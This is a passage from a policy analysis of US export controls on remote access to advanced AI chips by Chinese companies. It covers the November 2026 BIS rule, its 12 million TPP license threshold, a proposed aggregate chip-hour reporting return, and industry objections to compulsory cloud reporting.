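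These estimates also predate the November rule. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has since counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That sum cannot be converted into a number of chips without the chip models and contract lengths.

### The deals with known chip counts

Reports of three deals include the number of chips, and two of those deals were mentioned earlier. In the third, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026, ByteDance plans to use 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia through a provider called Aolani Cloud. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) puts the value of the hardware at more than $2.5 billion.

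The last column of the table is based on ChinaTalk's rate of about 2.5 H100s to one B200 and the assumption that INF Tech's Blackwell chips match the B200.

| Customer | Provider or location | Chips | Stage when reported | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data center in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | In use | 5,750 |
| Tencent | Japanese provider | 15,000 B200 | Agreed | 37,500 |
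| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | Planned | 90,000 |
| Total | | About 53,300 | | About 133,000 |

The three deals make up about a fifth of King's lower figure and an eighth of ChinaTalk's median. The rest of each estimate depends on projects whose size is less certain, above all the Johor cluster.

King notes that licenses for the H200 reportedly limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, while no such limit applied to renting. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so ByteDance's planned deployment alone would provide more computing power than a customer could buy under these licenses.

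### Why the scale no longer looks minimal

In January 2024 CSET told BIS that the number of Chinese companies seeking controlled chips through American cloud providers was "likely minimal", though it acknowledged having little data. It suggested that high costs might be deterring companies, along with China's data laws, which require a security review before a company can send "important data" abroad. It also expected that companies with a choice would be more comfortable using Chinese providers' foreign data centers, which BIS had just barred from buying controlled chips.

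CSET added that all of this might change if the best chips available abroad pulled further ahead of those in China, because training abroad would become cheaper and faster. That has largely happened, as Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips at the end of 2024 and US policy has kept them out of China.

CSET's expectation about providers was less accurate, since ByteDance went to Oracle and Aolani, and Tencent went to a Japanese company. Data laws also did not stop large developers from using clouds abroad. The evidence is mixed on CSET's view that companies doing defense or security work were unlikely to use foreign clouds at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technologies through cloud services in third countries, but "state-linked" covers many organizations with no military role.

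CSET's assessment was reasonable at the time, and it is also a good argument for collecting totals. When BIS was deciding whether to regulate the market, CSET told it that the market was probably tiny. CSET was well informed, but neither it nor BIS had figures to check this. With returns every six months, BIS could have seen when the assessment stopped being true.

### A sample return

BIS could use the monthly reports in the November rule as a model. They are due on the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, each must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the chip's export classification, product name and TPP, the quantity and the date. A report on use would keep the ultimate parent and the product name, and replace the quantity shipped with how long customers had the chips.

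Here is how a hypothetical provider with data centers in Malaysia and Virginia might fill one in.

- Period: January 1 to June 30, 2027
- Customers to include: every customer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, with no minimum size
- Chips to include: all controlled chips, whether the customer rents them directly or uses them through a managed service
- Capacity to leave out: anything sold to a reseller that files its own return

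| Country of ultimate parent | Chip model | Data center location | Chip-hours | Share reserved for over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | B200 | Johor, Malaysia | 52,128,000 | 75% |
| China | H200 | Johor, Malaysia | 17,376,000 | 50% |
| China | H100 | Virginia, United States | 6,516,000 | 0% |

The line on resellers prevents two companies from counting the same chips. The line on managed services addresses a gap that IAPS identifies in a Senate bill on remote access. The bill covers only infrastructure as a service, so a Chinese company could avoid it by training a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. A return limited to infrastructure as a service would have the same gap.

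Reporting the country of each customer's ultimate parent would remove the largest uncertainty. King's estimates range from 670,000 to 9 million mainly because nobody outside the providers can tell Chinese customers from others. The reported country would be only as reliable as the provider's ownership checks, and a customer behind a shell company might still appear under another country.

If reports named the chip model, analysts would no longer have to guess which chips a "Blackwell" deal includes or convert every chip into H100-equivalents, a measure that can mislead. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, has only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power but is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

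Reporting chip-hours would replace figures for planned capacity with figures for delivered capacity. ByteDance's 36,000 chips were still a plan when the press reported them, and ChinaTalk had to assign a range to every project whose real size it did not know. Dividing the chip-hours in the sample's first row by the 4,344 hours in the first half of 2027 gives an average of 12,000 B200s available to Chinese customers in Johor.

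The location would show how much of the total is in Johor, ChinaTalk's largest unknown, and would give BIS's enforcement staff the list of countries they were compiling in August. It would also separate use in the United States, which the November rule does not cover, from use abroad. Officials could check the Malaysian rows against other records. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These records would not show who uses the chips, but officials could ask why a site that imported 20,000 chips reported customers for only 5,000.

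The share reserved for over a year would show how much of the use is likely to continue, since customers with the long contracts that Tan describes will probably stay longer than those who pay by the hour. Of the 12,000 B200s in the sample, about 9,000 are under long reservations. Officials considering a restriction would know roughly how much business it would interrupt, and could see whether Chinese companies were signing new long contracts before it took effect.

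Even carefully completed forms would leave some uncertainty, because they have no field for what customers do with the chips and so would count work that BIS does not object to. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, exempts systems that only recommend products or content, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, presumably needs a great deal of computing for its recommendations.

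Providers outside American jurisdiction are the most serious gap, because they include the Japanese company in the Tencent deal and perhaps much of the market in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk suggests requiring Nvidia to tell the government who is using its chips in data centers that foreign companies run abroad.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia now requires partners to provide 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients and to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status. To show that it meets the 51 percent requirement, a partner must work out what share of its business is Chinese, which is most of the information required in the sample return.

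## Licensing remote access, with reports attached

A reporting rule does not prohibit any rentals. If the party in Thailand that allegedly supplied Moonshot had filed reports, US officials might have noticed the rentals before Kimi K3 came out, but the reports would not have given them the power to stop them. Supporters of licensing want BIS to decide whether to allow a rental before the customer gets access to the chips.

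They include the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Mike Lawler of New York introduced in the House. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, and the House select committee on China agree. BIS adopted much of their position in November 2026, when it began requiring licenses for large rentals in data centers outside the United States.

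### Renting as a way around the ban

Their main argument is that renting defeats the purpose of a ban on buying. The United States restricts chip sales because of what Chinese developers and China's military could do with the computing power, and a rented chip provides the same power as a purchased one. When the training run ends, the developer downloads the model and no longer needs the hardware. A ban that covers only hardware may therefore do little more than move the data center from China to another country, such as Malaysia.

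Trade patterns fit this account. As BIS tightened the controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies, according to National Law Review. Those imports also include chips for local customers and chips that smugglers sent on to China, so the totals don't measure how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

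Reports also tend to arrive late. The January 2024 proposal gave providers 15 days after a deal to report it, and a report filed every six months could arrive months after a 60-day training run had finished. Once a company has the trained model, it can copy or publish it, and cutting off its cloud account will not undo that.

Egan and Heim thought renting chips was safer than selling them because a provider can cut off a customer at any time. But that decision is up to the provider, which has little reason to cut off a paying customer. The January 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary close accounts only over malicious cyber activity. A license requirement would let officials refuse a rental or approve it on conditions, giving the government the leverage that Egan and Heim wanted to preserve.

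The argument depends on how BIS uses the power. If BIS refuses almost every application, the result will be close to the complete ban that Egan and Heim opposed. The argument is also stronger for some chips than for others. A Chinese company that cannot rent H200s can apply to buy them, but BIS presumes it will refuse licenses for sales of B200s. Renting was the only practical legal route to B200s, so a license requirement takes away access that Chinese developers cannot easily replace.

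### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS's main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would add remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the bill, apparently because BIS thought it needed the new power.

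No one would have to apply for a license or file a report under the Act until BIS wrote a rule specifying which chips, customers and amounts were covered.

The House text gives BIS broad authority to do so. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS could regulate foreign persons' access over the internet to items subject to the EAR. "Foreign persons" covers customers from every country, so BIS itself would have to limit a rule to Chinese customers. "Items" includes software and technology as well as chips, so BIS could apparently restrict the online software that its 2014 opinion left unrestricted. That would affect many companies that have nothing to do with AI training.

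The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service. This makes it less of a threat to ordinary software companies but leaves open the gap IAPS identified for managed platforms. The House text has no such gap. Adding managed services to the Senate text would close the gap there without covering all software.

The Act could make the most difference inside the United States. Chips in Virginia are subject to the EAR even though nobody has exported them, so a power over remote access could cover the Chengdu company's rental there, which BIS's November rule does not cover.

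The Act had not become law by November 18, 2026, when WilmerHale published its analysis. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress. Adding it to the annual defense bill, as Congress did with ECRA, would suit the Act because the defense bill usually passes in December.

### When the November 2026 rule took effect

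BIS released the rule without waiting for Congress. Its *News and Updates* page dates the release to November 16, 2026, and describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale thinks this unusual wording points to disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

Accounts of the rule give different dates because some refer to its release and others to its publication. WilmerHale says BIS issued it on November 15, while Jones Day says November 19. BIS confirms that it published the rule on November 19, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on publication.

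It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS takes comments and considers changes. The comment period runs to January 19, 2027. BIS's website listed no amendment as of December 5, 2026.

### The 12 million TPP test

The central provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips and servers when the supplier knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of access to companies from restricted countries. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one. The restricted countries are the same as in the 2023 requirement, and Hong Kong counts as part of China.

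National Law Review worked out how much hardware this represents:

| Hardware | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight |
| AMD MI325X | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 223 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 4 racks |

All the rentals with known chip counts are well above this threshold. If the chips match the B200, INF Tech's 2,300 come to nearly seven times the threshold, Tencent's 15,000 to 45 times and ByteDance's planned 36,000 to 108 times. The threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive in a year without a license.

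This threshold is much lower than those in the earlier reporting schemes. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 percent of its maximum speed would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS therefore wants to decide on many rentals that are far too small to train a leading model from scratch. These rentals could still be large enough to adapt such a model, or to run a finished one for many users.

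#### Whose use counts

Law firms describe the threshold differently. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access that companies from restricted countries receive at a data center. Katten refers to access for a single such company and advises operators to track each customer group separately.

If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same site, their total is about 15.8 million TPP. The rentals would require a license on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's. WilmerHale's reading would also require an operator to keep a running total for all its Chinese customers, which is close to what it would have to submit in an aggregate report.

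The count also includes chips in linked data centers, even if the link is only digital. If a customer rents 400 H100s at each of two sites and the provider runs the sites as one pool, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the supplier needs a license. It would not need one if the sites were separate. Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centers, so they may have trouble showing that any two are unlinked.

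According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them or provides models to it. If a Singapore start-up with 800 H100s supplied a model to a firm in Shenzhen, its data center operator could therefore need a license. The operator would have to ask the start-up who its customers were, and might have no contractual right to an answer.

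The rule does not define "remote access," and its test depends on the capacity a customer can reach. It therefore probably covers managed platforms, unlike the Senate's version of the Act.

#### Who must apply

The supplier has the first duty, but a data center can change its customers after the chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, and whoever makes the change must get authorization, even an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn the recipient in writing that later providing access above the threshold will require one.

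Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement. The EAR normally exempts some foreign products that contain a small share of controlled American parts, but a company cannot use this "de minimis" exemption if it knows the product will serve a prohibited use. License exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without an individual license, do not apply either.

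BIS can also tell a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a license. The company can then no longer argue that it did not know about the risk.

BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on selling the best chips to Chinese companies. It has yet to show how different the outcomes will be.

### Rentals that already existed

A data center that was providing a "significant volume" of computing to companies from restricted countries before the rule was published can continue only if it obtains a license within 90 days of the effective date. Counted from November 19, the deadline is February 17, 2027, by which time the operator must have the license, not just have applied for it.

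A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that BIS did not define "significant volume" in this provision, though it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. WilmerHale adds that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licenses would provide relief from. If an operator received its chips in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, nothing has been exported and the use has not changed. A&O Shearman says the consequence of not getting a license is "future export restrictions," which would matter greatly to an operator that needs more chips but much less to one that does not plan to expand.

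The deadline could nevertheless give BIS its first broad view of large Chinese rentals abroad, because every operator that wants to continue them must apply within the same three months. That view would still be incomplete, because an operator that ends its Chinese contracts need not apply, and one that thinks its volume is not "significant" might not apply.

#### The older test for majority use

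BIS's other test, which it reads into the 2023 requirement, is whether a company from a restricted country uses more than half of a data center's computing. This test has no minimum size, so the two tests catch different rentals, as these examples with a single Chinese customer show:

| H100s at the data center | H100s the Chinese customer uses | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
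| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes, 15.8 million | No, 10% |
| 500 | 300 | No, 4.7 million | Yes, 60% |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes, 23.7 million | Yes, 75% |
| 2,000 | 500 | No, 7.9 million | No, 25% |

Only the last rental falls outside both tests. The second rental shows that even a small data center may need to know what share of its computing each Chinese customer uses.

BIS says that companies that violated the older requirement should voluntarily disclose the violations. These disclosures could reveal rentals as far back as 2023, which nothing else in the rule would do. Two recent cases show what a company might gain by disclosing. In June 2026 Bosch, a German manufacturer that had disclosed illegal shipments to Huawei and its affiliates, agreed to pay BIS about $36 million, half the value of the goods. In February BIS had fined Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, twice the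 value of its illegal shipments, the legal maximum. The cases also differ in other ways, and a company that believes the older requirement never covered rentals may see no reason to disclose them. Katten advises companies to talk to a lawyer before deciding whether to disclose.

### Shipments to five countries

The rule also requires a license for controlled chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS chose these countries because it thought chips sent there were at high risk of reaching prohibited users, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement.

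A supplier that files monthly reports does not need this license to ship to a recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The 12 million TPP test still applies. Suppose an American company's Malaysian subsidiary receives 5,000 B200s and plans to rent 2,000 of them to the Chengdu company. The shipment is exempt from the country requirement, but the supplier still needs a license because the rental comes to 72 million TPP, six times the threshold.

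### What the rule tells BIS

The rule does not require providers to report how much computing their Chinese customers use. BIS will instead get information through several duties that serve other purposes.

| Duty | Who carries it out | What it covers | Does BIS receive it automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for a remote-access license | The supplier or the data center operator | Planned access above 12 million TPP | Yes |
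| Apply for a license to ship to the five countries | The supplier | A planned shipment, whoever the data center's customers are | Yes |
| File monthly reports | Suppliers shipping to US-owned recipients in the five countries | The parties and their ultimate parents, destination, additional end users, detailed export classification, product name and stock number, TPP, quantity and date | Yes |
| File for the recommender exclusion | The supplier | The customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks carried out | Yes |
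| Obtain know-your-customer records | The supplier, from the foreign data center | Whether persons from restricted countries own or control any of its customers | No |

#### License applications

Applications should produce the most useful information, because BIS can ask questions before it decides. It will presumably ask who the customer is, which chips the customer will use and what for. Even when BIS refuses an application, it learns how much computing a Chinese company wanted and where the company hoped to get it.

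However, an application describes only planned use. A customer with permission to use 5,000 chips may use 2,000, or may leave after a month. Applications for the five countries cover more shipments but may contain less information about Chinese use, because a Malaysian company with only local customers also has to apply.

#### Monthly reports

The monthly reports record chip deliveries. For example, if Oracle, an American company, expanded its cluster for ByteDance in Johor, the reports would name Oracle as the recipient and give the number of chips. A supplier would have to apply separately for a license covering ByteDance's access. If Oracle instead rented the new chips to dozens of small Chinese companies, BIS might receive only the monthly reports.

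The field for additional end users could reveal more. BIS uses the phrase "remote end user" in explaining the older test, so a supplier that knows a shipment is for one large tenant may have to name that tenant. Suppliers are unlikely to name every small tenant.

#### The recommender exclusion

The recommender filing comes closest to a report on Chinese use, because it includes the customer's name and the amount of computing power the customer can access. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify for the exclusion.

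BIS will therefore get some of its clearest figures on the use that concerns it least. The exclusion requires that access be exclusively for recommendations, so a company that recommends videos and trains a language model on the same chips cannot claim it. But the filing describes the use the supplier expects, and a supplier cannot easily see what a customer runs on chips in someone else's data center.

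Katten also found a contradiction in the rule. The regulatory text excludes recommender systems once the supplier files, but BIS's preamble gives operators that serve them 90 days before they need a license. If BIS follows the preamble, license applications will replace these filings for existing customers.

#### Know-your-customer records

The know-your-customer duty may produce the most information, but most of it will stay in companies' files. A supplier that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must obtain details of the data center's customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included control as well as ownership so that Chinese companies could not avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

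If the data center cannot or will not answer, and the supplier ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to insist on answers. A Malaysian data center that wants more Nvidia chips will have to answer questions about its customers that no American law previously required it to answer.

These records could help BIS investigate a particular data center. They would be much less useful for calculating a national total, because BIS would have to request them from many suppliers, and suppliers to the same data center would hold overlapping information. A supplier also needs to establish only whether Chinese customers exceed the threshold, not by how much they exceed it or how long they used the chips.

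Operators may soon keep better figures than the rule requires, because Katten advises them to track how much capacity they allocate to each customer group across linked sites. It also advises them to ask customers how they will use that capacity and to write audit rights into their contracts. An operator that follows this advice will have much of the information it needs for either a transaction report or an aggregate report.

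### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

The rule that made H200 sales to China possible, BIS (2026), also calls for information about remote users, though the chips themselves go to China. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow these sales to approved customers, and the rule took effect on January 15, 2026. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919 against a limit of 21,000.

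An applicant must show that:

- the sale will not reduce the worldwide chip production capacity available to US customers;
- the Chinese buyer has procedures for complying with export controls, including customer screening;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product's performance and security.

The applicant must also supply the list of remote users, which matters most when the buyer is a Chinese cloud company that will rent the chips out again. A large cloud company could have thousands of customers, and the applicant's list could soon be out of date.

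The January rule is stricter than the November one about identifying who uses the chips. It requires the names of remote users without a 12 million TPP minimum, so it should reveal small customers that the November rule misses. BIS could have a better list of the companies using H200s in a Shanghai data center than of the Chinese companies using the same chip in Virginia. Neither list would show how much each company used the chips.

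### Hours, small rentals and American data centers

The threshold measures how much capacity a customer can access, and the rule does not require anyone to report how long the customer has it. Two thousand B200s count as 72 million TPP whether the Chengdu company rents them for 90 days or a year, but the 90-day rental comes to 4.32 million chip-hours and the one-year rental to 17.52 million. BIS might learn the planned length from a license application, but it would not automatically find out whether the customer stayed that long.

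Customers below the threshold can also use more computing than customers above it. A Chinese company that rents 333 B200s all year stays just under the limit and uses about 2.9 million chip-hours. A company that rents 2,000 for a month needs a license but uses only 1.44 million. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, the 333 chips could perform nearly 10^25 operations in the year, about a tenth of the figure in Executive Order 14110.

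Rentals below the threshold will probably become more common, because Chinese companies now have a reason to stay under it. BIS may see the chips arrive if the data center is in one of the five countries. In Japan or Europe, a supplier with no knowledge of a prohibited use generally needs no license and files no monthly report, so BIS would learn about small Chinese rentals only by asking for the supplier's records.

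The rule does not cover rentals inside the United States. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent 2,000 B200s in Virginia, where its provider would not need a license or have to file a report. American surveillance law may discourage this, but the rule still gives the company a reason to consider moving its computing to the United States, even though the US government wants to restrict it.

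BIS can attach conditions to licenses, so it could fill part of the gap by requiring every license holder to file a return like the sample in the previous section, with chip-hours for each Chinese customer. BIS would then see actual use for the largest rentals abroad, including any customer that used far more or less than its application suggested. Unlicensed rentals would still be missing, so figures for a 333-chip cluster in Osaka or a 2,000-chip cluster in Virginia would have to come from a separate reporting rule.

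## The case against compulsory reporting

Cloud companies and their trade associations objected strongly when the Commerce Department proposed customer checks and training reports in January 2024. *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership* (Friedman 2024) reports that BIS received nearly 500 comments. Opponents argued that customers would leave for foreign providers, that the checks would cost more than the information was worth, that customers would stop trusting American providers, and that foreign governments would object.

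Some of the main critics still accepted some form of reporting. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, supported a reporting threshold such as 10^26 operations but wanted customers to file the reports. The technology trade group CCIA (2024) and ten other associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce and SIIA, signed a joint letter that suggested limiting the AI reports to "countries of concern", which would presumably leave reports on Chinese customers in place. CSET opposed restrictions on Chinese customers but saw value in reports about them.

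| Who objected | What they opposed | Reporting they suggested or saw value in |
|---|---|---|
| BSA | Identity checks on every foreign customer, and AI reports by providers without a clear threshold | Reports by foreign customers on their own use above a threshold |
| CCIA and ten other associations | Identity checks as the main defense against hackers, and AI reports on customers from all countries | AI reports limited to countries of concern |
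| CSET | Restrictions on Chinese customers' access | Reports on how much Chinese customers use controlled chips |

### Customers could move to foreign providers

In its comments to BIS, CSET noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world's cloud market in early 2023. CSET expected foreign companies to take business from them if the United States acted alone. Yotta, an Indian provider, had ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order another 16,000. A foreign provider could avoid the limits on US persons by taking Americans off its China sales team.

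CSET was writing about restrictions, but BSA thought that identity checks alone could drive customers away. A customer may choose a foreign competitor if an American provider has to verify their identity before opening an account and the competitor does not. BSA suggested avoiding the delay by letting customers start work while the provider checks them.

Heim and Egan, who support reporting, also warned that American cloud companies might transfer their foreign data centers to foreign owners to escape the rules. They thought data laws and the advantages of a nearby data center would limit such transfers at first.

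If customers did leave, the total reported by American providers would fall even though Chinese companies were using as much computing power as before. Officials might wrongly conclude that demand had dropped.

The Tencent deal shows that a Chinese company can find 15,000 B200s at a foreign provider. But American providers had no duty to report when Tencent signed, so the deal is not evidence that reporting would cause more such deals. BSA, CCIA and CSET did not estimate how many customers would leave because of reporting alone. Reporting would probably drive away far fewer customers than a ban, because reported customers could keep using their chips and moving a large training project is expensive.

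The November 2026 rule also weakens the argument as it applies to large customers. If the Chengdu company were renting 2,000 B200s in Virginia and moved to Japan to avoid a report, its 72 million TPP rental would now need a license there, and BIS would probably learn more from the application than it would have from the report. But customers below 12 million TPP can still move freely, and they are the ones BIS would learn about from an aggregate report but not from licensing.

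Chinese companies could also turn to Chinese chips. Tan reports a concern that the cost of vetting customers will push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips too, though Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond to the November rule by training models in China and running them overseas. They would be responding to licensing, however, and a reporting rule would give them much less reason to change.

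### What checks and reports would cost

BSA told Commerce that to identify foreign customers, providers would in practice have to check every customer. Staff would have to read documents in different languages and search for each customer's owners, even when the customer was small or publicly traded. BSA expected this to be expensive because it probably went far beyond what providers already did. Neither BSA nor the 11 associations gave a dollar figure.

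#### The comparison with banks

Heim and Egan expected companies to complain about the cost of their cloud scheme. They cited an estimate that know-your-customer compliance cost financial firms in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022. They argued that their scheme would cost far less because it would cover only customers using more than 10^26 operations, while banks' duties affect every customer and every transaction over $10,000.

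The banking figure in the comparison covers more than KYC checks. Heim and Egan's source, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, gives $56.7 billion as the cost of all financial-crime compliance, so KYC alone must cost banks less.

Their argument about the cloud depends on the threshold being very high. They calculated that a training run of 10^26 operations would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and, at $5 per chip-hour, cost at least $350 million. The table applies the same price and period to lower thresholds.

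| Rule | Smallest rental it covers | Cost of that rental for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Egan's scheme, at 10^26 operations | About 48,000 H100s | About $350 million |
| License requirement of November 2026 | 758 H100s | About $5.5 million |
| Aggregate report with no minimum | One H100 | $7,200 |

The November threshold, measured in chips, is about 63 times lower than Heim and Egan's. An aggregate report could cover rentals that cost less than the $10,000 bank transactions they used for contrast. Their argument that few customers would be affected therefore does not apply to aggregate reports.

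Writing the reports would still take fairly little work, even at the November threshold. If Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, they can have at most about 1,350 rentals of 758 H100s or more at once. The real number must be much lower, because some deals involve tens of thousands of chips. Even if each report took one person a full week, 1,350 reports would take 26 people one year.

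Most of the cost would come from checking customers. Heim and Egan had a better answer to this objection, which was to cover only controlled AI chips. They thought other computing probably made up most cloud use, so providers would not have to check the many customers who rent only ordinary servers. The January 2024 proposal would have required checks on foreign customers of those servers too.

#### The government's estimate

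BIS estimated that the January proposal would cost $271,000 to $171.7 million a year, which works out to about $11,000 for each affected company at the low end and $93,000 at the high end. The higher total is only 0.3 percent of the bank figure.

Neither average is a good guide to a particular company's costs. The high estimate includes all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although the Department of Commerce (2024) acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell cloud services. The low estimate assumes that half of the affected providers would spend no time learning about the rule, because many already collected similar information. A large cloud company with customers around the world could face much higher costs than either average. The department priced seven tasks but did not include lost business, which BSA considered a serious risk.

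The November rule's customer checks already impose some of these costs on foreign data centers, so for them an aggregate report would mainly add the work of sorting bills. Providers in Virginia would have more new work.

#### What the information is worth

The 11 associations doubted that identity checks would catch hackers, who could lie about who they are, and cited a presidential advisory committee that had reached a similar conclusion. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2024) also highlighted the drawbacks of using identity checks to deter abuse. The argument is persuasive for hackers, who may need only a few servers for a short time, but less so for a company like Tencent, which would find it hard to negotiate a $1.2 billion contract under a false name.

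In comments on the January proposal, CSET (2024) questioned why BIS wanted to monitor training more than the use of finished models. The harm a model does depends largely on how people use it, and a hacker can use an existing open-source model without training anything. This is a good objection to reports that cover only training, but a report of total chip-hours would count both training and use.

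Government staff would also have to review the reports. BSA predicted that Commerce would need many more staff to review providers' annual certifications, most of which would contain little new information. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found BIS already stretched by hardware controls. Aggregate reports would be easier to handle. If the 25 core providers in Commerce's low estimate each filed twice a year, BIS would receive 50 reports a year.

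### Reporting on a competitor

Large cloud companies often compete with their customers. Google and Microsoft develop AI models and also rent computing power to other developers. Alibaba uses other companies' chips abroad and runs its own cloud business.

Such customers had good reason to dislike the January proposal. The reports would have included a training run's size and completion date. A competitor could use these to estimate when a new model would appear and how powerful it might be.

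BSA pointed out that providers often do not have all the information the reports required, such as a customer's past security failures. Many deliberately limit their own access to customers' data, and their contracts may require them to. To complete a report, a provider would have to ask its customers for secrets, so a customer could reasonably worry about what both the provider and the government would learn. BSA and the 11 associations also questioned whether US privacy law allows such reports.

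Providers already bill customers for chip-hours, so a provider would learn nothing new about a customer's plans by compiling an aggregate report. But the report would not always conceal an individual customer's use from the government. If ByteDance were Aolani Cloud's only Chinese customer, Aolani's total for Chinese customers would be ByteDance's use.

BSA also objected to the January proposal's requirement that providers describe their foreign customer bases and state how many customers they had. It argued that this would damage trust in American companies and undermine US opposition to similar demands by other governments. It also argued that the information would not help catch hackers, because individuals, not "customer bases", carry out attacks. The argument about trust could apply to any aggregate report, but the one about hackers does not apply to a report meant to measure Chinese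 use.

BSA proposed instead that foreign customers report their computing use directly to the US government. The provider would only check that a customer had filed the required notice. This would keep a customer's secrets from a competing provider, but the government would depend on Chinese companies to describe their own use accurately. The government also could not calculate a national total from these reports, because customers below the threshold would file nothing.

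Chinese customers would probably lose less trust in American providers than other customers would. If Tan is right that Chinese companies prefer foreign data centers because of American surveillance, many of them already do not trust American providers to keep their data confidential. A French or Japanese company may have more trust to lose, which is a good reason to limit any reports to Chinese customers.

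### Objections from other governments

The January proposal caused some concern in Europe because it covered customers from every foreign country. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes a report to President Emmanuel Macron by French AI experts. They warned that American plans for customer checks and reporting threatened privacy and trade secrets, and thought the plans could also slow AI development in other countries and reinforce American dominance.

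Allison and Triolo thought new reporting rules could encourage Europeans who wanted to restrict American cloud companies. France had already reacted badly to the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American law that made it easier for US courts to obtain data stored abroad. Trade bodies representing Japanese and German industry also signed the joint letter with CCIA. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2024) warned that the AI reports could create conflicts of law and undermine international cooperation on AI standards.

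Limiting reports to Chinese customers would answer much of this criticism, because French and Japanese companies would no longer appear in them. It would not help a Malaysian data center that had to report its Chinese customers to the US government. Extending the duty to more providers is the best remedy for the first objection, because it would make it harder for customers to avoid reports by changing providers, but it would strengthen this objection.

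Host governments responded fairly mildly to the November 2026 rule, which goes much further than reporting. A Singapore government spokesperson said the country does not condone companies using their links to it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies there (Head Topics, *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*), though Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls itself. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

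Both countries want to keep buying American chips and have a lot at stake, so their cooperation does not prove that they are happy with the rule. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in a worst case where data center operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He said lenders will wait if nobody can tell them when the chips will arrive.

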